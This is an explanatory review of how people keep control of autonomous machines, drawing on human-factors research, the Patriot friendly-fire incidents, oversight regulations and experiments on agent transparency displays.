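# Countermeasures for safer human-machine teaming: keeping people in control of autonomous agents

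## What human-machine teaming is and how people lose control in it

In human-machine teaming, people share work with machines that act on their own. Examples include a driver supervising a car that steers itself along a motorway, a crew flying with an autopilot, a technician working beside a robot arm, and a programmer letting a software agent edit files and run commands. Research on teaming grew out of human factors, the branch of engineering and psychology concerned with how people use equipment, and much of the older evidence comes from aircraft and process plants. The central practical problem in teaming is that a person usually stays responsible for the outcome after the machine has taken over most of the actions.

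A human-machine team consists of one or more people and one or more machines that depend on each other's actions to reach a common goal. The machine is an autonomous agent, which means it chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each one. A tool, such as a drill, does only what its user makes it do at that moment. A fully independent machine reaches its goal whatever the people around it do. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine close to this kind, an automated warehouse cart that plans where to put the stock and treats people only as obstacles to steer around.

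Lyons and colleagues also compare a pilot's attitudes to two machines he might trust with his life. He sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much as he would pick a floor in a lift, because its function is rigid and easy to verify. But he would probably recoil if asked to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of his wingman. Some researchers build this difference in attitude into the definition of a team. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, requires the machine to have a distinct role that people recognise, and *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* reserves "teaming" for the closest kind of collaboration, with social bonding as well. These definitions are too narrow for judging safety. A driver may think of lane-keeping software as a gadget and feel no bond with it, but if the software depends on him to watch the road and he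 depends on it to steer, a failure by either can cause a crash.

A person is *in the loop* when the machine proposes an action and waits for consent, and *on the loop* when the machine acts unless the person stops it. In the experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants monitored four agents that detected and labelled targets, and each participant worked under both arrangements, among others. Under "consent", the participant had to approve the agent's label. Under "veto", the agent went ahead, and the participant could review the label and change it. A distracted person therefore holds up the work when in the loop but lets everything through when on it. Some on-the-loop machines wait a few seconds for a veto before they act, while others act first and leave the person to correct the result. Correcting afterwards is tolerable for a label on a map but useless for a missile. Designers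 grade these arrangements more finely, as levels of automation.

### Four conditions for control

Neither position guarantees control. A person controls an outcome only if they have the information, time, skill and authority to change it.

For example, a supervisor might be working alone on the night shift at a waterworks, where a program doses the chlorine. A fouled sensor reads low, so the program adds far too much. She could fail to correct the dose in four ways. In the first, her screen shows only the target dose and a green light, not the chlorine actually in the tank. She has an hour, knows how to dose by hand and is allowed to, but has no reason to think she should. In the second, a good display shows her the overdose at once, but the water leaves for the town in two minutes and the valve takes five to close. In the third, she has the display and the hour but has never dosed by hand,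 so she cuts the chlorine too far and sends out untreated water. In the fourth, she has the display, the time and the training, but the software accepts a manual dose only with the password of the day manager, who is asleep.

In every version, the company could truthfully report that a person was supervising the process. A countermeasure is a feature of design, procedure, staffing or training meant to prevent a loss of control or limit its harm. The example also shows why a countermeasure can work as intended and still make no difference, as when someone has a better display but the valve closes too slowly.

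### Bainbridge's argument

Automation tends to remove the first three conditions by itself. The classic account of how it does so is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. She wrote mainly about process plants and used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one expected.

Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him. The designers' own errors then become a major source of trouble. They also leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks they could not think how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

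The operator is left with two jobs, watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level in a few actions, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes the output swing around the target. After monitoring for long enough, an experienced operator may become a novice again. Because manual takeover usually happens when something is already wrong, it calls for an operator with more skill and a lighter workload than average.

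Knowledge fades in much the same way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom theory is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills.

Operators who know how a plant generally behaves also need to know its current state. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person monitoring an automated plant who must act at once has no time to do this, and has to decide with minimal information.

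People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge concluded from laboratory studies of vigilance that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the plant uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more variables than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable.

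Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. When a China Airlines jet lost power in one engine, the autopilot masked the problem by lowering the left wing to compensate. Once the autopilot was off, the aircraft rolled to the right and went into a steep descent.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation, which hardly ever needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training that person. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present, which would have given them practice without formal training.

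Bainbridge based her argument on reasoning and scattered studies, and did not count how often operators of automated plants failed. She also cited work that complicates it. Ephrath and Young had found that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that the autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator. The argument is strongest for processes such as flight, which nobody can simply stop. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommended that the plant shut itself down, which removes much of the difficulty. For failures that run their course in seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she recommended not building the plant.

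Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, argue that the human factors profession's usual remedies (training, procedures and design) can also enlarge the problem they are meant to solve. Bainbridge had already noticed this with procedures. Employers train operators to follow written instructions, but the instructions cannot cover every event, so employers also rely on operators to supply the intelligence that the instructions lack.

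### Situation awareness and related terms

Researchers now discuss much of this as situation awareness, which the human factors engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1995. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* lists its three levels as perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status into the near future. A driver whose car is steering itself sees brake lights ahead (perception), understands that the queue is stationary and that the car is not slowing (comprehension), and expects a collision in about four seconds (projection). Someone can perceive everything and still fail at the third level. Theorists disagree about whether the term refers to a state of mind or the process of reaching it, and *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice* found this division throughout the commentaries it reviewed. The choice affects how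 researchers measure situation awareness. They can sample the state by quizzing people in the middle of a task, or follow the process by recording eye movements.

Situation awareness includes understanding what the machine is doing. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. SA Technologies, Endsley's consultancy, lists the accident as a possible error of mode awareness, in which the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. Pilots can know the weather and terrain well and still be wrong about what the automation will do with a number they enter.

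The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the loss of awareness and skill in a person who only watches a machine work, which shows when that person must step in. Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice, and then making the program fail. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the system. The researchers thought the most likely cause was the shift from working out the answer to receiving it. If so, telling people to pay attention will not help much, because the loss comes from the kind of work the design leaves them.

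*Complacency* means checking the machine's output too rarely because it has seemed reliable. A person with *automation bias* prefers the machine's answer to other evidence, even when that evidence is correct.

In the waterworks example, the supervisor's response to a laboratory sample with a high chlorine reading depends on which problem she has. If she is complacent, she does not look at it. If she has an automation bias, she reads it but believes the program instead. If she is out of the loop, she may well believe the sample and take over, but then be unable to work out the right dose. Low situation awareness is the broadest of the four terms, since a tired operator in a plant with no automation can have it too.

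Complacency and automation bias need different treatment, although some researchers want to merge them because both reflect the same misuse of automation. Both lead to over-reliance, which means accepting what the machine does, or leaving it unchecked, when it is wrong. But a reminder to look at the sample helps only the complacent supervisor, not the one who has already read it. "Complacency" is also a slightly unfair word. Someone who checks a machine that errs once in ten thousand cases will find nothing 9,999 times, which will probably lead her to check less often.

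### Three grades of evidence

Evidence that a countermeasure works comes in three grades. The strongest is a lower rate of crashes, injuries or losses in real use among people who have the countermeasure than among comparable people who do not. The second is behaviour in real use, such as how often drivers on ordinary roads look away from the traffic. The weakest is performance in a laboratory or simulator, such as how many seconds a volunteer needs to take the wheel.

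Success at the lowest grade may not carry over to real use, mainly because failures are much rarer there. An experimenter who has an hour with each volunteer must stage a failure or two in that time to have anything to measure, while a good machine in service might fail once in a year of daily work. If Bainbridge was right about attention and skill, these are different tasks, and an alert that rouses someone twenty minutes into a novel experiment may do little for someone who has seen nothing go wrong for months. Volunteers also know that someone is watching them and that nobody will die.

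Better behaviour in real use may not reduce accidents. The behaviour may be a poor stand-in for what matters, as with the operators who filled in the log without taking in the numbers. People may offset the safety gain by relying on the machine in worse conditions. Or most of the accidents may come from a few users who have switched the countermeasure off. Accident rates are hard to compare because serious accidents are rare and the groups seldom match, but they directly measure what the countermeasure is meant to reduce.

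Almost all research labelled human-autonomy teaming is at the lowest grade. O'Neill and colleagues searched for every empirical study in which at least one person and one autonomous agent worked interdependently toward a common goal, and found 76. Field studies were eligible, but none met the criteria. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) cites this review as finding that "most" studies were laboratory-based, but O'Neill and colleagues wrote "all". They add that the teams were students brought together for the study, doing simulated tasks with limited consequences. Fifty-seven of the studies simulated military or emergency work, and 45 used teams of one person and one agent.

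By O'Neill's count, 70 of the studies measured performance, 39 workload, 24 trust, 23 situation awareness, 15 coordination and 6 shared mental models (how far team members have the same picture of the task and of each other). Performance here means the score on a simulated task, so the studies could not measure accidents in real use.

The review found that more autonomy for the agent generally went with better results, but this doesn't answer Bainbridge's argument, which concerns what happens after months. In 11 of the 15 studies that varied autonomy, more autonomy meant that the agent took over more of the tasks, and a laboratory session is too short for anyone's skill to decay. A 2026 review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, finds that extra autonomy can help or hurt, depending on how people and machine share control and whether the person can still maintain awareness.

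The other finding is that all-human teams nearly always outperformed teams that included an agent. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, also from 2026, similarly reports that mixed teams score lower on coordinated awareness of the situation. Researchers attribute this to agents that anticipate and coordinate poorly, especially during unexpected events. This partly supports the worry about rare cases, though the evidence again comes from simulations.

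The review has two gaps that matter to designers. O'Neill and colleagues left out physical robots because a robot's bodily presence might change how people respond to it. Their search also ended in May 2020, well before programmers began giving agents built on large language models access to files and commands. Researchers continued to depend on simulation after that date. *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming*, by Chung, Holder and colleagues, classified 68 empirical studies by sorting the 25 testbeds used to run them.

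## Deciding which decisions stay with a person

Designers of a human-machine team must first choose who does which part of the work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides any task into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage can be automated separately. Hospital software might flag abnormal readings, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers the drug. A hospital could leave the diagnosis entirely to software and the treatment entirely to a doctor, or the reverse.

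Each stage also has levels. The usual scale for decisions has ten and is based on one that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for undersea vehicles. At level 4 the computer suggests one option. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. At level 10 it ignores the person. Similar levels later appeared in official guidance. For example, *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists them from high to low.

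Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Designers can miss this if they assume that each step up the scale removes some human work and leaves the rest unchanged. A doctor who used to make diagnoses and now approves them needs different skills and probably has a duller job.

### Consent, veto and review afterwards

On this scale, consent is level 5, veto is level 6, and review afterwards is level 7. A software agent that shows an approval prompt before deleting a file works by consent.

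Requiring a person's consent only helps if that person would notice a bad proposal, so it can be less safe than it looks. Crocoll and Coury (1990) had volunteers identify aircraft with an aid that supplied information about the aircraft's status, a recommendation, or both. When the aid was wrong, performance fell more among volunteers who received recommendations than among those who received only status information. People who see the machine's recommendation before deciding are no longer checking it independently.

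Cummings and Mitchell (2007) found slight evidence against vetoes when they tested several arrangements with people planning for a group of drones. Performance tended to be worse in the veto condition, particularly when the plans needed frequent changes, but each condition had only three participants and the p-value was 0.07.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards gives the reviewer as much time as she needs and lets her look across many cases for patterns that no single case would reveal. It suits reversible actions and recurring errors that each do little harm.

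Few experiments compare all three on the same task, so the choice rests mostly on whether anyone can reverse the action and whether there is time to judge it. If the action is irreversible and there is time, consent is the obvious choice. If there are only seconds to judge an irreversible action, neither consent nor veto gives a person much control. The important decision then comes earlier, when someone chooses where and when to switch the machine on and what it may act against.

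### What more automation costs when it fails

The main evidence on how far to automate is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. It covered 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. One arrangement had a higher degree than another if it automated later stages, more stages, or the same stage at a higher level.

The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by result. They counted results as tied when the difference was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

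| Measure | Experiments | Average tau as automation rises | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation went with better routine work and worse recovery. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and awareness are much less reliable. Awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments that measured it, did not change in four and rose in two. Tau, a rank correlation, also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so a designer can't use it to determine whether recovery took two seconds longer or failed altogether.

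The most useful finding for a designer is that people tended to perform worse after a breakdown when automation had chosen the action as well as interpreting information. Across six experiments comparing these two kinds of automation, the degree of automation correlated positively with routine performance (+0.68) and negatively with performance after a breakdown (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues favour the explanation that choosing actions keeps a person aware of the situation in a way that helps when the machine stops. They recommend keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery is a serious concern. They also reject the rule of thumb that a medium level of automation is best, since they found no level below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

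The −0.90 is somewhat doubtful, though, because the results for the individual experiments imply that only two of the six measured recovery, and members of the meta-analysis team had run both. Being careful at the boundary between interpreting and deciding is sensible, but there is little evidence for that boundary.

### Does the trade-off appear in real plants?

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the same predictions with licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. Eight crews carried out procedures manually and with three degrees of computer support. In each scenario a relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to stop the leak by closing another valve. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite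 of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and handling the failure did not appear.

Several members of the meta-analysis team, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They objected first that the valve had failed while the procedure software still worked, so the software should have helped crews manage the fault. They also criticised the awareness questionnaire because it asked operators how important various readings were, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt further out of the loop with more automation. Eight crews might have been too few to reveal a difference, and the study had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance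 during the failure.

In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more scenarios to increase the statistical power and still found no effect on response time or task performance (p = 0.78 and 0.70). They have since suggested that unfamiliarity with new software could explain the operators' ratings.

The objection about the valve is only partly right. The stuck valve kept the software from proceeding to its next step, and a machine's failure to act counts as an automation failure even if none of its own parts is broken. But software that stops is much easier to notice than software that continues with a wrong answer, so designers can learn little from the nuclear study about silent errors, the kind that worried Bainbridge most.

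Other studies in realistic settings also report better results from automation than laboratory studies do. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that in railway signalling, perceived workload fell as automation rose, during both normal and disrupted periods. Performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation, although a middle level gave much of the benefit. However, disruption from late trains is a different test from automation giving wrong instructions.

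Jamieson and Skraaning go further and argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so we should not expect to deduce performance in a plant from laboratory averages. On the other side, Gawron (2019) documented 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, which shows that experienced crews can have problems with it too. But the list leaves out flights without problems, so it cannot show that crews with less automation would have crashed less often. Wickens and colleagues themselves call the question open for real workplaces, which seems fair. Neither side's evidence covers the slow loss of manual skill.

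### Working out when more automation pays

Even if there might be a trade-off, a designer still has to decide whether it is worth making. Suppose extra automation raises success in routine cases from 95% to 99% but cuts recovery from automation failures from 80% to 50%. In 10,000 cases, of which 100 involve an automation failure, it prevents 396 routine errors (4% of 9,900) and adds 30 unrecovered failures (30% of 100). If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the extra automation is clearly worthwhile.

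Now let *p* be the share of cases in which the automation fails. With equal costs, the gains and losses balance when

0.04 × (1 − *p*) = 0.30 × *p*

which gives *p* = 0.04 / 0.34, or about 12%. Below that rate of failure, more automation pays. If an unrecovered failure costs 100 times as much as a routine error, the right-hand side becomes 30 × *p*, and the balance falls to 0.04 / 30.04, about 0.13%. The machine may then fail in no more than about one case in 750.

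The ratio of costs changed the answer by a factor of almost 90, so an honest estimate of what the worst failure would cost may help the designer more than knowing whether the machine fails 1% or 2% of the time. The recovery rate is harder to estimate because it depends on practice. A team that rehearses failures every week will recover from more of them than one that meets its first failure after two years.

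### Letting the division change

The division of work can change. In an *adaptive* scheme the machine changes it, for instance by taking over a task when the person's performance drops or a particular event occurs, while in an *adaptable* scheme the person changes it. Bainbridge's plant operators in effect made their plant adaptable without permission when they switched to manual on the night shift while managers were away.

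Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether occasionally returning to manual work keeps people alert. Volunteers in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine system, and some of them did the task by hand for a short period mid-session. Afterwards, this group detected more of the automation's failures than people who had only monitored. The benefit came from doing the work for a while, so a fixed schedule might work about as well without a system that senses the person's state.

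The comparison between adaptive and adaptable schemes is less clear. Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012) trained 36 people on a simulated process plant for three hours and tested them for four, under noise and in quiet. One group set the level of automation themselves (adaptable). For the other two, either events or their own performance triggered the changes (adaptive). No scheme had a clear advantage in performance. The people who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

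An adaptive machine can hand back a task just when the person is looking elsewhere, and the person also has to keep track of who is doing what. An adaptable machine requires the person to make decisions about workload when they may already have too much work. Fixed schemes at least let people learn who does what. People probably tolerate changes in the division of work better when they start the changes themselves, but the evidence doesn't show that this makes them safer.

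### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, consent and veto both failed within two weeks on the US Army's Patriot, a ground-based battery that shoots down missiles and aircraft.

On 23 March a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both of its crew. In 2004 the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The computer's criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its identification equipment had lost power.

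The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The Army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had covered generic threats more than false alarms. The board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed if the crew had waited. The battery was also working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew therefore lacked information about the wider airspace that would have helped them doubt the classification.

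On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified his jet as a ballistic missile. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), the crew had no clearance to fire but ordered the launchers to the ready state in case they received it. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired once the launchers were ready.

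The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic, which made sense for the heavy missile attacks the designers expected. But Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. About 60 Patriot units were scanning the sky, potentially sighting friendly aircraft millions of times, and the panel noted that with so many sightings even a very improbable error could kill someone. It recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

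In the terms of the four-stage model, the Army had automated the gathering and interpretation of information and left the decision to a person, at least in the Tornado case. But the crew had almost no information beyond the machine's interpretation, and too little time and training to make the decision well. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had treated automation as a reason to use less experienced and less thoroughly trained crews. Bainbridge would have advised using more experienced and more thoroughly trained ones. Adding a second approval to the firing sequence would have done little to protect the Tornado unless the second person had information the first lacked.

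### What the rules require

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Designers must allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment when choosing where, when and against what to activate the weapon, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. The military must test these weapons under realistic conditions, give trained operators an interface they can readily understand, and provide clear procedures for switching the weapons on and off.

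The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts several classes, including weapons that defend bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attack under an operator's supervision. Patriot in its automatic mode seems to belong to that class. The exemption is understandable, since nobody can deliberate over each missile in a salvo, but it means the kind of system that killed Lieutenant White doesn't get the extra review.

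Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to civilian systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for some police and border uses. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

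These duties do not apply yet, so nobody can say whether Article 14 prevents harm. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

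### Can people do what the rules assume?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and he doubts that such rules can work. Most depend on a person recognizing when the algorithm is wrong and overriding it. Green argues that the research shows people instead defer to bad advice and override good advice, and that neither a right to override nor an explanation of the output reliably fixes this.

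Green thinks the oversight policies also cause harm, because an agency can more easily adopt a doubtful algorithm if it can promise that a person will check every result. He would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before starting.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. After an accident, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where attention focused on the operators' mistakes much more than on the design that had made those mistakes likely. The later case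 of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 also fits. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, and the safety driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.

One reply to Green is that he has shown oversight often fails, not that it must. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that for oversight to succeed, the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, enough self-control to act on them, and intentions that fit the role. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2024), accepts that individual overseers will be fallible or biased and wants institutions built on that assumption, with shared decisions and checks on the overseers. Both replies concede most of Green's premise, and the oversight they defend takes design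 and resources, well beyond naming someone as the overseer.

Article 14 arguably goes some way towards this, since it puts duties on the provider and Article 26 puts them on the employer. These duties also answer part of Elish's complaint, because an investigator can ask whether the company gave the operator the training and authority that the law requires. The weak point is automation bias. A person can be aware of the bias and still have it, and Article 14 doesn't prescribe a test of whether overseers catch errors.

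An employer could run such a test before putting a screening system into use by planting known errors among its recommendations and counting how many the reviewers reject, as well as how many correct recommendations they reject. If the reviewers miss most of the planted errors when errors are fairly common, they are unlikely to do better in actual use, where errors may be much rarer. A good score would be weaker evidence of how they will perform, because reviewers who expect planted errors will look harder than usual. The employer would therefore have to keep planting errors, unannounced, for as long as it relied on the reviewers.

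## Showing the operator what the machine perceives, plans and doubts

A reviewer can catch a machine's error only if she can see something that contradicts the machine's answer. The Patriot crew in Kuwait saw almost nothing of that kind. The display has to provide this evidence, which makes transparency a countermeasure. Transparency here means how far a machine shows its state, reasons, predictions and uncertainty to the person supervising it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) points out that engineers who build remotely operated robots use the word in the opposite sense, to describe a control system that the operator stops noticing.

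### What each side needs to know

According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a team has good *team* situation awareness when every member knows what they need to know for their own job, and good *shared* situation awareness when members have the same picture of the facts their jobs have in common. Nobody needs to know everything, and a screen that showed everything would be hard to use.

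Suppose a rescue coordinator uses planning software to send three drones over a flooded valley. She and the software both need information about which bridge she wants photographed and by when, which drone is going, who is steering it, and which airspace is closed. Only the software needs the motor temperatures, unless one of them is about to end the flight, and only the coordinator needs to know that a family has phoned from a house near the bridge. Some facts matter to both in different forms. If a rescue helicopter is on its way, she has to radio its crew, while the software has to keep the drones out of a block of airspace until three o'clock.

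The coordinator's picture of the situation can easily differ from the software's, because people and software get their information from different sources and interpret it differently. If the screen shows what the plan relies on, she can spot the software's mistake. If the list of closed airspace leaves out the helicopter's area, she needs a way to add it, and the software should then redraw the route around it so that she can see the correction took effect. The software can also check her commands against its own data. If she orders a landing in a car park and the drone's camera shows water there, the screen should show the conflict before the drone descends.

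The operator and the machine can check each other only when they have separate sources of information. If both rely on the same broken river gauge, they will make the same error, and comparing their conclusions won't reveal it.

Designers have given much more thought to informing the person than to informing the machine. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research. Of these, 35 concern showing the robot's status to the person, and five concern giving the robot information about the person. Surprisingly, only three contain the important requirement that a decision aid notify the operator when it cannot handle a problem.

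### The transparency model on one screen

The best-known guide to what a supervisor's screen should show is the SAT model, from the US Army Research Laboratory report *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). The model applies Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) to the machine. Many of the report's display ideas come from drone-control designs, so they suit the flooded valley.

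Level 1 covers the machine's state, goal, progress and plan. On the coordinator's map, a dashed line from drone B to the bridge shows a proposed route. The line becomes solid once she approves the route, so she is unlikely to mistake a suggestion for a flight under way.

Level 2 shows the reasons for the plan. The size of each drone's icon shows how soon it could arrive, and the opacity shows how well its equipment suits the task. Drone A is closer to the bridge but has no thermal camera, so its icon is large and faded. She can see at a glance why the plan sends drone B, which might otherwise look like an error. A grid of blocks next to each icon represents the battery. Coloured blocks show how much charge each part of the plan will use, and a red line marks where the drone must recharge, so she can see whether a new plan would cross it.

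Knowing the machine's reasons also helps the operator when a data source fails. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, Bhaskara (2017) recounts Joseph Lyons's example of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows how the robot locates them can take over when someone has compromised the sensors.

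The reason shown to an operator need not describe the machine's actual computation. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a US military planning system that hides its processing and has the operator compare options by measures such as fuel use and time to target. That may be enough for choosing between plans, but it is less useful for finding a fault in the planner, because a bad route can still come with a tidy comparison.

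Level 3 covers what the machine predicts and how uncertain those predictions are. The coordinator might see that drone B should arrive between 14:32 and 14:45 and land with a fifth of its battery left, and that the arrival window is wide because nobody has measured the wind in the gorge.

The levels work better as a checklist than as a scale. Endsley's levels build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, though Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this. The boundaries between levels are also unclear. The model lists the machine's past performance under both reasons and predictions, and the battery grid, which counts as a reason, is also a forecast. Two experiments on "level 3" may therefore have tested different things. A later paper from the same research programme, *Situation awareness-based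 agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), argues that the model must also cover information passing from the person to the agent.

### Whether operators do better when they see more

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) reports the most encouraging experiment. (A "UxV" is any unmanned vehicle.) Participants directed a mixed group of vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, an agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. Each participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent, made plan A wrong.

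The lowest level showed only the plan. The middle level added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The highest level added uncertainty, using see-through icons and short notes, for example that fog might affect speed in ways the agent could not predict. The figures in the top row are differences between the results given in Bhaskara.

| Information on the screen | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected |
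|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Showing the machine's reasons helped people both accept good advice and reject bad advice. Showing its uncertainty helped them considerably in rejecting bad advice but made almost no difference to whether they accepted good advice. Response time and workload did not rise with transparency, although earlier research had found that both did.

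The result is less reassuring than it looks because the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the agent's advice was wrong. A real planner with an outdated map would produce bad routes and convincing reasons for them. Participants also had access to the fact that made the advice wrong. A machine's omission is probably easier to notice than a false reading when there is nothing to compare the reading with.

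The agent was also wrong far more often than a useful product would be. Someone who always chose plan A would have been right in 62.5% of missions. Weighted for the mix of missions, the figures in the table come to about 68% correct with the plan alone and 86% with the fullest display. If the agent were right 95% of the time, and people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice at the same rates as in the study, they would be right about 89% of the time with the fullest display, six points below what they would get by always accepting. With a better agent, though, people would accept more of its advice, including more of the bad advice. A designer should therefore measure how often a display leads people to reject good plans as well as how often it helps them catch bad ones.

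*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (Stowers and colleagues, 2016) separated predictions from uncertainty, which Mercado's highest level had combined. Barnes and colleagues report that adding uncertainty improved performance again, mostly in rejecting bad advice, but Bhaskara points out that the published results lack the statistics needed to judge this. Usability appeared to fall when the screen showed uncertainty. If both findings hold, people did better with a display they liked less, so designers who choose a display by asking users which they prefer may pick the less effective one.

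Wright and colleagues found that adding information to an agent's explanation could cancel its benefit. Their participants guided a convoy while an agent suggested changes of route. They accepted fewer bad suggestions when the agent gave a brief reason, such as dense fog in the area. Adding the time of the report removed this improvement, probably because operators then had to work out whether an hour-old report of fog still mattered. This complicates the sensible view that a display should show the age of its data. It may be better to highlight old data only when it could change the decision, for instance when the airspace list is older than the last known closure.

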